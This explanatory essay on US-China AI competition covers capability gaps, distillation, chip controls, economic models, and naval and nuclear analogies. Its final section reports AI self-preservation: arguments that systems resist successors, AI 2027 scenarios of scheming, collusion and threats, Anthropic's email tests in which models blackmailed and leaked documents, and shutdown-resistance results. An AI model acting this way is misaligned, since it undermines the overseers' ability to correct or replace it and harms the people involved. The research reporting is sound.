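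Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously. Followers can copy inventions without repeating the research, and it would be nearly impossible to stop them from buying a robot or chip and taking it apart. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI might direct workers in German factories to build better robots, which would then be in Germany.

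He concludes that the leader could still outgrow everyone else, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, which would mean blocking sales that make its own companies rich. In the version he thinks most likely, the United States and its allies form a bloc and extend current chip controls to outgrow authoritarian states. Members might still worry about the precedent, because if 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. A shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

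### When a temporary lead feeds on itself

Sytsma's (2026) RAND report, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models this contest between growth and copying. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time. In the model, the two sides differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have.

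The gap in quality would close on its own as knowledge spreads, and the gap in use would close as the leader's market fills up. But wider use can produce experience that improves the AI, and better AI encourages wider use. Let a and b be the rates at which the quality and use gaps would close on their own, β the effect of use on quality, and ρ the effect of quality on use. If hardware is plentiful, the lead grows when βρ is greater than ab.

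In one of Sytsma's examples, a and b are 0.2 while β and ρ are 0.9, so βρ (0.81) exceeds ab (0.04). The lead grows even though the follower copies quickly and AI doesn't speed up its own development. In another example, where progress stalls, a and b are 0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The lead shrinks because βρ (0.005) is less than ab (0.0625). If hardware is scarce, the leader may still extend its lead by spending its extra income on more hardware.

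Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values and a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about half of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. When investment responded quickly, this happened in 46 percent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 percent with a two-year one. But the two sides converged in about 20 percent of runs, however long the head start was. In the model, a longer head start makes the gap become large sooner but has little effect on whether it grows.

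These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the range of values Sytsma chose for the number that governs the gap in quality. He drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and any positive value means that a better system widens its own lead, as in an intelligence explosion. About five eighths of the runs therefore assumed this, and the model's equations make all of them diverge. These runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps, and the other 1,500 or so produced the remaining 82.

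The simulations are therefore better evidence about what an intelligence explosion would do than about whether one will happen. In runs without one, leads usually faded or grew slowly. The model also leaves out accidents and loss of control, and assumes that AI can replace all human labour.

Sytsma then let the follower restrict the leader's access to chips and slow its expansion once the leader was five times richer. A medium-strength response prevented the hundredfold gap in 68 percent of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6 percent of those with one. A follower that fears an intelligence explosion therefore has a reason to act before it can tell whether one is coming.

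### Measuring the gap between the United States and China

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models differ by months. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards institute NIST, runs its own tests, some of which it keeps private. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 this way, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered another Chinese model.

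Other estimates express the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported one from Stanford's AI Index, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported one from Bloomberg Intelligence. A third appeared in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily.

| Date | Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to late 2025 | Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
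| April 2026 | Stanford, in Caixin Global | Best American and Chinese models | 2.7 percent |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and the best American models | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average since January |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | American and Chinese models | 6 percent, down from 9 in May |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and earlier American models | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
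| October 2026 | China Daily | Best American and Chinese models | About 3 percent |

Raschka's December figure of 93 days, also for open-weight models, is at the low end of the estimates given in months. The gaps given as percentages look much smaller, but a small difference in average scores can hide a large difference in ability if many of the tests are easy. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98 percent on a mathematics contest and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99. On rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 42 and 78.

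The estimated gap also depends on which tests are used. DeepSeek's V4 was about two months behind the American frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose, but eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which reduces the risk of picking flattering ones, and it used questions developers had never seen, which are hard to train for. But CAISI is part of the US government, and its choice of subjects could still favour American models.

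CAISI uses a statistical method that estimates a model's ability and each task's difficulty together, so success on a hard task counts for more. It scored V4 at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4's. If V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

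Even one institute's figures can be hard to reconcile. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were four months, or 8 points on its index, behind the best models. It also found that the best models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. Both findings can be true if the best models have recently improved faster or in jumps.

Estimates of the lead also depend on who released a model last. In July, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had shrunk from three years or more in 2022, by some experts' estimates, to months, and then seemingly to weeks after Moonshot and Alibaba released new models. Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post. By September, newer American models had pushed Moonshot's Kimi K3 well down the rankings.

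K3 was also much further behind at some tasks than at others. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a second test, with 41 flaws to exploit, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, whereas the best models did so about 20 times. The gap would therefore be larger for a state mainly interested in cyberwarfare than for a company that wanted help with web design.

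Leads between companies have been much shorter than the lead between countries. In Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook OpenAI's best model on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI retook the lead with o3 after 16 days, though the margins were within the uncertainty of the scores. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. A country with several developers near the frontier can stay ahead even if its top company falls behind, because another of its companies is usually close behind the leader.

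### Distillation and the new chip rule

The American government accuses Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation", ABC News reported in September 2026. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one American official called distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials have defended it as a standard technique.

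The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. American companies try to stop their public models from helping with attacks, so those models may give few useful answers to copy. But a model whose developer focused its own research on coding would show the same pattern, so K3's uneven scores are only weak evidence of distillation.

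In November 2026 the United States tightened two of these channels. A new Commerce Department rule restricts Chinese companies' access to overseas data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic have strengthened their defences against distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes both as attacks on tactics Chinese developers have long relied on. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) says the measures are delaying Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5.

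Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Suppose each new Moonshot model is three months behind the frontier at release. With six months between releases, the lag grows from three months to nine before the next model arrives, and averages six. With 12 months between releases, it grows to 15 and averages nine. Losing overseas computing could therefore add about three months to the average lag even if each new model still started only three months behind, and having fewer chips would probably increase that starting lag.

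That forecast comes from unnamed sources, and Chinese companies may have an interest in exaggerating or playing down the damage. If their models fall behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible. If Chinese companies had kept up mainly through distillation, American companies could pause without being overtaken. But if the main problem was a shortage of chips, Chinese companies could use the pause to find more and catch up.

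### What unreleased models hide

All these measurements depend on models that outsiders can test, and leaving out restricted models can make a large difference. On CAISI's test of developing software exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Anthropic's publicly available Opus 4.8 scored 38. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations, scored 57, more than doubling Anthropic's lead.

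Companies' announcements also give some evidence about their internal systems, and in autumn 2026 they suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI were close together. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal model had found the paper's central algorithm ten days before OpenAI's release.

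On 23 November both companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, as Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). On 5 December they jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

If one company were a year ahead, the other would be unlikely to match it on several famous problems within days or weeks. But the dates may make the race look closer than it is. A company that hears about a rival's result has a strong reason to publish its own at once, whether it finished weeks ago or just now. The announcements also contain no information about Chinese developers' internal systems.

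Hidden systems matter most if AI speeds up AI research, because a developer can use its best model for that work before anyone outside has seen it. With the six-month lag in the earlier table, the leader's advantage grows from 2 times to 11 times in less than five and a half months. That is shorter than Moonshot's usual interval between major releases, so a rival that judged the leader only by its public models could miss the whole change.

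## What a superior system does to an older one

When a rival releases a stronger AI system, the older one can still do everything it did before. An AI that schedules a factory's deliveries, for example, still schedules them just as well. Its owner loses something only if the value of the work depends on doing it better than somebody else.

Some uses of an AI system depend on how it compares with a rival's. An attacker breaks into a network if its system finds a flaw before the defender's system repairs it. Two trading firms may notice the same mispriced share, and the faster one takes most of the profit. In a negotiation, each side gains by predicting the other better than the other predicts it. Other uses, such as scheduling deliveries, only require the system to meet a standard. A rival's better system doesn't raise that standard, at least until it helps a competing factory sell more cheaply.

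Economists often model a relative use as a contest for a prize. If the leader's capability is L and the follower's is F, the follower gets a share equal to Fᵏ/(Fᵏ + Lᵏ), where k measures how much a small advantage counts. In an absolute use, a system earns the full value if it reaches the standard and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose L is 100 and every use is worth 100:

| What the follower gets | F = 99 | F = 90 | F = 50 |
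|---|---|---|---|
| Contest where small advantages count for little (k = 1) | 50 | 47 | 33 |
| Contest where small advantages are decisive (k = 20) | 45 | 11 | 0 |
| Absolute use with a standard of 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Absolute use with a standard of 95 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A follower at 90 gets 11 in the decisive contest, against the leader's 89, but it gets as much as the leader where the standard is low. It gets nothing under the high standard until its next system reaches 95. That target is fixed, whereas in the contest the follower has to catch up with a leader that is also improving.

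A stronger AI system makes an older one obsolete for hacking only against defenders who use the stronger system to find and repair their flaws first. A hospital that never updates its software is still exposed to the older one. In September, an American AI developer found that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). In a joint report, the chairmen of that committee and the House committee on China conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Five months is hardly less than six, and the more important change is that a follower has reached a dangerous standard.

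### Why customers leave or stay

Whether a customer leaves an overtaken model depends on how much a correct answer is worth to them. Suppose the best model answers 96 percent of questions correctly and costs 5 cents a question, while an older one answers 93 percent correctly and costs 1 cent. If a correct answer is worth $1, the best model nets the customer 91 cents a question and the older one 92 cents, so the customer keeps the older one. If a correct answer is worth $100, the best model nets $95.95 a question. The older one would net only $93 even if it were free, so its developer couldn't keep the customer by cutting the price.

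Customers don't always get to choose, because developers also withdraw old models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many users complained. Some of them evidently preferred the older model, regardless of how the two models scored on tests.

The House chairmen's report shows large companies choosing models that are not the strongest. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that American firms are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had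 deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its flagship Composer 2 on a base model from Moonshot.

The committees chose companies that were already using Chinese models, so these cases can't show how common the practice is. But they show that a second-best model can be good enough for customer service and as the starting point for a commercial coding product.

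A model can gain users without earning its developer money. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, because they downloaded the models and ran them on computers in the United States. The chairmen think Beijing is accepting losses now to make other countries dependent later. They point to new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and to reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

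DoorDash's experience only partly supports that warning. The company expected to need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but IANS reports that it could switch models almost immediately in most other uses. A company can also keep running a model it has already downloaded even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions.

### HMS Dreadnought and the leader's own fleet

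A leader that introduces a superior system may destroy more of its own strength than its rival's. The usual example is HMS Dreadnought, a battleship Britain completed in 1906. Its main guns were all large, whereas earlier battleships carried a mix of large and medium guns, and its turbine engines made it faster. It made all other battleships obsolete, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, and Britain had more of those than any other country.

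In a hypothetical case, one navy has 40 old battleships and its rival has 20, so it leads by 20 ships. If only the new type counts, and the leader has built the first one, its lead falls to one. Contemporaries criticised Admiral Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, for giving up Britain's advantage in this way, and a new naval race with Germany began in 1906.

Britain nevertheless kept its lead. 1914-1918-online counts 29 British dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers (faster ships with similar guns and thinner armour) by the outbreak of war. Dreadnought had made Britain's older ships less valuable, but Britain still had the shipyards that built them. Similarly, a developer whose AI model becomes obsolete still has its chips and researchers.

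The old battleships were too weak to face modern ones, but they could still shell forts. In 1915 Britain and France sent mostly pre-dreadnoughts against the Turkish forts at the Dardanelles, partly because these ships were expendable.

Historians disagree about whether Fisher made a mistake. Ross's *HMS Dreadnought (1906)* describes John Brooks's argument that Britain should have kept to its older policy of letting others innovate and then outbuilding them. Brooks argues that going first encouraged the rivalry Britain wanted to avoid, and that another gradual improvement to its existing designs would have delayed the race without making Britain less safe.

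The main objection to Brooks is that somebody else would soon have built such a ship. An Italian designer, Vittorio Cuniberti, published a plan for one in 1903, and an American naval officer proposed another that year. Japan's Satsuma and America's South Carolina were also all-big-gun designs, though The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship* points out that neither had Dreadnought's turbines and that neither navy saw its ship as a break with the past. There is therefore stronger evidence that the new armament was coming anyway than that the whole design was. If other navies would soon have built all-big-gun ships, Britain gave up only a few more years of advantage from its old fleet and gained a lead in the new type.

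Historians also disagree about what Fisher meant to do. Arthur Marder, whose work dominated the subject for decades, saw Dreadnought as part of a modernisation meant to contain Germany. Later historians, including Jon Sumida, Charles Fairbanks and Nicholas Lambert, argued that Fisher mainly wanted to save money and protect worldwide trade, and that he preferred battlecruisers and submarines to battleships. Ross notes that the navy's 1905 budget provided for four armoured cruisers and only one battleship, and sees Dreadnought as a demonstration of technology for the ships Fisher preferred.

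*Naval History by Conspiracy Theory* (2015) attacks the methods behind this newer account. It accuses Lambert of calling war plans a smokescreen when they contradict his theory, and other revisionists of blaming missing evidence on a cover-up. Only about 2 percent of the Admiralty's registered files survive, so a missing document proves little. Fisher also created a Home Fleet made up mainly of the newest battleships and based it on the North Sea, which is hard to explain if he thought battleships were obsolete.

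If the revisionists are right, Fisher helped to start a battleship race with a ship he regarded as a step towards something else. A government could likewise help to start an AI race with a system it built as an experiment, because rivals respond to the system they see and cannot know why it was built.

### The American nuclear monopoly

Even a very large lead can fail to bring dominance. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* observes that experts and officials often compare superintelligence with the first atomic weapons. The United States alone had these weapons from 1945 to 1949.

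The American monopoly on atomic bombs gave the United States surprisingly little control over the Soviet Union. Moscow rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946. Czechoslovakia's communists took power with Soviet support in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. The United States supplied the city by air and sent bombers to Britain, but it did not force the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

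One reason is that the United States had few bombs during its monopoly. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that it had nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. These could have killed enormous numbers of people, but probably could not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning much of Western Europe in reply. That army was an older kind of weapon, but it could still hold the territory it occupied. American leaders would also have had trouble convincing anyone that they would destroy Soviet cities over Czechoslovakia.

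The monopoly may still have prevented something worse, such as a Soviet attack on the Berlin airlift. It is good evidence that a superior weapon does not automatically bring dominance, but weaker evidence about the bloodless victory that Bostrom thought would be more tempting.

### Could a superior AI cancel a nuclear deterrent?

A nuclear deterrent is an absolute use, because a state that can destroy a few of its enemy's cities doesn't need to match the enemy's arsenal. Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy but is quite safe from invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, which goes to the side that will accept the greater risk of nuclear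 war. A weak state may therefore win if it cares more about the outcome.

Only weapons that would survive an attack count towards deterrence, though, and their survival depends on whether one side can hide them better than the other can find them. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment considered the kinds of attack that Aschenbrenner imagines and said deterrence would probably survive better sensors, hacking and missile defence.

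Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They are quiet, seawater blocks radar, and the search area can cover tens of millions of square miles. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors, but a submarine's owner could respond with decoys and jamming. Trucks that carry missiles look more vulnerable, because AI is good at picking out objects in huge numbers of images. But their owners can hide the trucks under netting, drive them faster or build dummies. None of these measures requires an AI as good as the attacker's.

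An attacker would also need near-perfect results. Suppose a state has 50 hidden launchers and submarines, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.99^50, or about 61 percent, so there is a 39 percent chance that at least one survives. To be 95 percent sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.9 percent chance against each. Winter-Levy points out that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

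A missile defence that stops most warheads can still be likely to let at least one through. If it had an independent 95 percent chance of stopping each of 20 incoming warheads, it would have only a 36 percent chance of stopping them all.

These calculations assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. An AI might find every launcher by the same method, which would make complete success more likely, but one mistake in the method could ruin the whole attack, and nobody could test it beforehand. A president would have to risk the country's cities on the AI's estimate of its own chances. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could make that estimate reliably, since thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody had ever carried out.

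Lalwani and Winter-Levy are least certain about attacks on command networks. AI is already good at hacking, and outsiders know little about how well these networks are protected. But states have backup systems, and cutting communications might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. Fearon sees a greater danger in conventional war, where an AI that blinded the enemy's forces while protecting its own side's networks could bring quick victories. This advantage might win a fight over a disputed border or island, even if a state could not safely use it to conquer a nuclear power.

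### Could the leader simply outspend its rival?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that nuclear deterrents have survived mainly because defeating them costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. AI could reverse this by doing most of the design, testing and paperwork that make military equipment expensive. Pimpale thinks costs could fall about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. A state with a large AI lead could then afford surveillance satellites, underwater drones and interceptors on a scale its rival could not match. The rival could build more missiles, but might spend more on each one than the leader spent on countering it.

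In Pimpale's example, the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. Even a tenfold cut would not be enough, because the interceptor would then cost $1 million, the same as the missile, and cheap decoys would still favour the attacker.

Pimpale also uses the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend between about half and two thirds of their money on research and administration. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require much lower spending on materials, components and production. He expects savings there too, because development and testing account for much of the price of specialised parts, and because military products carry extra costs for security and compliance. His argument makes a large fall in costs plausible, but it doesn't show that they would fall tenfold.

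The two sides also disagree about how quickly the weaker state could respond. Fearon, Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect each new threat to lead to countermeasures, as it did in the Cold War. The United States tracked Soviet submarines well for parts of the 1960s to 1980s, but never well enough to destroy the Soviet deterrent. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues that a state without comparable AI could not improve its defences fast enough and would eventually lose its power, and that nuclear weapons would probably only delay this.

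Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff could change the answer. But satellites and interceptors would still have to be built and launched, and Fearon stresses how many decisions separate a clever design from a working military force. A few months' lead is therefore unlikely to neutralize a well-protected deterrent, unless hacking alone could do it. The effect of a lead of many years is much harder to judge, because the leader would have time to build the equipment while its rival fell further behind.

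Doubt about a deterrent can be dangerous even if the deterrent would work. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate submarines reliably could make a state less confident that it could retaliate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) argues that states with less confidence in their surviving forces are more likely to take risks with AI in their nuclear systems. These states might automate the detection of attacks or prepare to launch as soon as a warning arrives.

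In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. A government that expected to lose its missiles within minutes might not give an officer in his position enough time to make that judgment.

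## How an AI system might respond to being replaced

Most writers on AI races treat AI systems as tools, like battleships, that have no interest in whether a state replaces them with better ones. Others argue that an advanced system could have such an interest and might act on it.

Their argument has three premises:

- The system has lasting aims, which it pursues across many tasks.
- It foresees that a stronger system with different aims will take its place or compete with it.
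- It can do something about this.

An AI system could resist being replaced without fearing death or valuing its own existence. A system that aims to make as many paper clips as possible can't make any once its owners switch it off, and a successor with a different aim would use the steel for something else. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, adds that talk of an AI's aims and fears can be metaphorical, because for the argument to hold, the system only has to act as if it had them.

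Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the first premise in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their aims line by line, so a system may end up with aims nobody chose. Yudkowsky and Soares also think a superintelligence would have a reason to get rid of humanity, partly because people could build another superintelligence to compete with it.

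### Why a successor might have different aims

People worry about building AI systems more capable than themselves because they can't be sure what those systems will aim for. Salib, a law professor, argues that an AI system would have the same worry about a stronger successor, even if both had the same training goal.

Suppose a developer rewards an AI for making paper clips. The AI makes them by bending wire, and comes to value bending wire for its own sake. It then trains a stronger successor with the same reward, but the successor finds that casting clips in moulds is faster and comes to value casting. The developer gets more paper clips, but the first AI has created a successor that competes with it for metal.

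In a simple experiment with a similar result, researchers trained an AI to open locked chests with keys, in a setting where chests always outnumbered keys. The AI learned to value the keys themselves, so when it was given twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, even though the extra keys were useless.

Salib expects AI systems to become able to improve themselves before they can control what their successors value. He expects them to recognise the danger of a successor with different values even earlier, so they would have a reason to refuse to improve themselves. He predicts that progress will stall for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". But developers now train new models whether or not the old ones approve, so a system could delay its successor only if people depended on it to do the research. Salib also accepts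 that an AI might gladly be replaced by a successor that fully shared its priorities.

### Acting early, bargaining and shaping the successor

Like the declining state in Fearon's theory of preventive war, a system that expects a stronger rival has reason to act early and to distrust its rival's promises.

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that any AI with sufficiently far-reaching aims would seek the means to defeat its rivals or force them to give way. Those rivals could include its own developers, governments, and other AI projects and their systems. Even a well-meaning AI might arm itself, because it could not be sure that another well-meaning AI was telling the truth about its aims. Weapons would also strengthen its position in negotiations, whether or not it planned to use them.

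The closer the other projects were, the sooner the AI would have to act. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams succeeded at random times within a year, the second would typically follow the first by about eight hours. They admit that most AI teams are not trying to build general intelligence. With ten serious teams, the gap would be more like a month. An AI in a hurry might use cruder and more destructive methods than one with time to plan.

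An AI that turned on its developers early would gain another enemy and lose their help. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore expect systems that cooperate with their owners to pull ahead at first, especially if those owners are armed forces that want to use AI against other countries. In their account, a race between states to build AI turns into an arms race between the AI systems. A government could infer little from its AI's cooperation during this period about what the AI would do later.

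A system could try to influence its successor's values instead of fighting it. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that an AI testing a stronger version of itself would face the same difficulty as its human developers, because the new version might resist being switched off if it failed the test. The older system would therefore have its own reasons to study alignment, but it would be trying to align the successor with its own aims.

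### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) imagines an AI race between the United States and China. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds Agent-4, a system better than any human at AI research. Agent-4's aims differ from those its developers intended. It holds back research that would lead to its replacement and plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4.

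OpenBrain's researchers find signs of this and want to stop using Agent-4. But the Chinese project is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests.

The Chinese system also has its own aims, and it recognises what Agent-5 is doing. The two make a secret deal against the humans, while each warns its own side about the other to get more weapons. In 2029 the governments sign a peace agreement under which a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, replaces both AIs. The public believes Consensus-1 will serve both countries, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs and later kills almost everyone.

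The joint successor might solve the problem of broken promises. Both sides would install it in stages and check each other's progress. If one side broke the deal when the replacement was 30 percent complete, it would have to fight the 30 percent of its own computers that already ran the new system, as well as all of its rival's computers. This would work only if each side could verify what the new system valued, which nobody can do today.

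A 2026 follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, has Agent-4 resist when the American government orders its shutdown. It gains support in other countries and forms an alliance with the Chinese system. The two put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent and expect it to fall as a loyal American AI overtakes them, so they threaten enormous destruction and negotiate. Agent-4 gets a quarter of the resources beyond Earth and the Chinese system gets half. The United States and its allies get the remaining quarter, although they would probably have won a war. The American AI accepts these terms because, unlike the other two, it cares about the people who would die.

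These scenarios show how the steps of the argument could fit together, but they are not evidence for it, because their writers chose every step. *AI 2027* compares its task to predicting the course of a third world war, and has a second ending in which people stay in control.

### Tests of models facing replacement

The best-known experiment on how models respond to replacement is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025. It gave 16 models from several developers the job of managing email at a fictional company. Each model read that a new system would replace it that day, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The researchers counted how often each model tried to blackmail him.

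In one version, the model had an assigned goal, such as serving American interests, and its replacement had the opposite goal. In another, the model had no assigned goal, and the emails described the replacement as having the same priorities and simply performing better. These are some of the results, from 100 runs each:

| Model | Blackmail when the replacement had opposite goals | Blackmail when it had the same goals |
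|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

GPT-4.1's behavior fits the argument that a system that cares only about its goal has no reason to resist a better system with the same goal. Claude Opus 4's high rate in both versions needs another explanation. Some models wrote that they could not verify the replacement's priorities, some reasoned that their own removal must be bad for the company, and some simply treated self-preservation as important. Anthropic suspected a mixture of these causes.

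The experiment was contrived. The researchers adjusted the story to make blackmail more likely, left the models few other ways to protect their goals, and placed the compromising information where the models could hardly miss it. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it knew of no such case in real use. The blackmail rates therefore don't measure how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office.

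The models might also have recognised an obvious test and played along. In a further experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those where it said it was a test. This is some evidence that the test did not exaggerate the behaviour, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its choices.

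Other early tests found resistance less often. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes one by Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o1 model, given a strong goal and signs that it would soon be replaced, tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2 percent of runs. In a shutdown test by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 prevented its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, but in only 7 of 100 with one.

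A newer benchmark tests for bias rather than sabotage. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini and colleagues (2026) ask a model whether a company should replace one AI system with another. The model answers as the current system, the proposed replacement or a neutral adviser. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), the benchmark detects bias when a model invents switching costs when answering as the current system but dismisses the same costs when answering as the replacement.

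### Results on newer models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), the newest large test, covers seven models that were current in October 2026. The researchers took records of real and simulated programming work, inserted a request to stop, and gave the model a way to check that the request came from an authorised person. They ran 63,000 of these tests in total.

Most models nearly always stopped when asked. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply in no more than 0.3 percent of tests on each of the three sets of tasks. The highest failure rate was 11.7 percent, for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on one set. Even 0.3 percent means about nine failures in 3,000 requests, which could matter for a system that millions of people use.

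When Fable 5 had no way to check a stop request, it kept working in 23 percent of tests on one set of tasks. But when the researchers hid unauthorised stop requests in files, it stopped for only 1 of 32, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. A model that ignores a stop request may therefore be guarding against an impostor.

The models' stated reasons also had little to do with survival. They often said that the request was suspicious, that the task came first or that they had nearly finished, though many gave no reason. These explanations may not be the real causes, and some models carried on even after confirming that a request was genuine.

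These results are better evidence that models will obey a shutdown request than that they will accept being replaced. The requests did not mention a stronger successor with different aims, and the models had only the goals in their instructions. Biyani and colleagues note that they did not test for aims acquired in training or for attempts to stop people from requesting a shutdown, so an AI that had persuaded its operators never to switch it off would have passed.

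### Do AI systems care whether they continue?

A model whose aims last only as long as its current task has little reason to resist being replaced next month. It might ask for a few more minutes to finish, as some did in the October tests, but it would not plan against its successor. Developers constantly replace today's models, and nobody has shown that these models have the stable, long-term aims the argument requires.

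A group of AI systems might act to preserve itself even if no single member would. In *AI 2027*, individual copies of Agent-4 do not mind being shut down, because this happens all the time in their work. But Agent-4 as a whole resists replacement, much as a company tries to survive even as its employees come and go.

A system could also turn against its owners even if it didn't care about its own survival. In another of Anthropic's experiments, the model read emails guaranteeing that it would not be replaced, but the company's new direction conflicted with its goal. All 16 models passed confidential documents to a competitor that shared the goal, in 4 to 100 percent of trials depending on the model.

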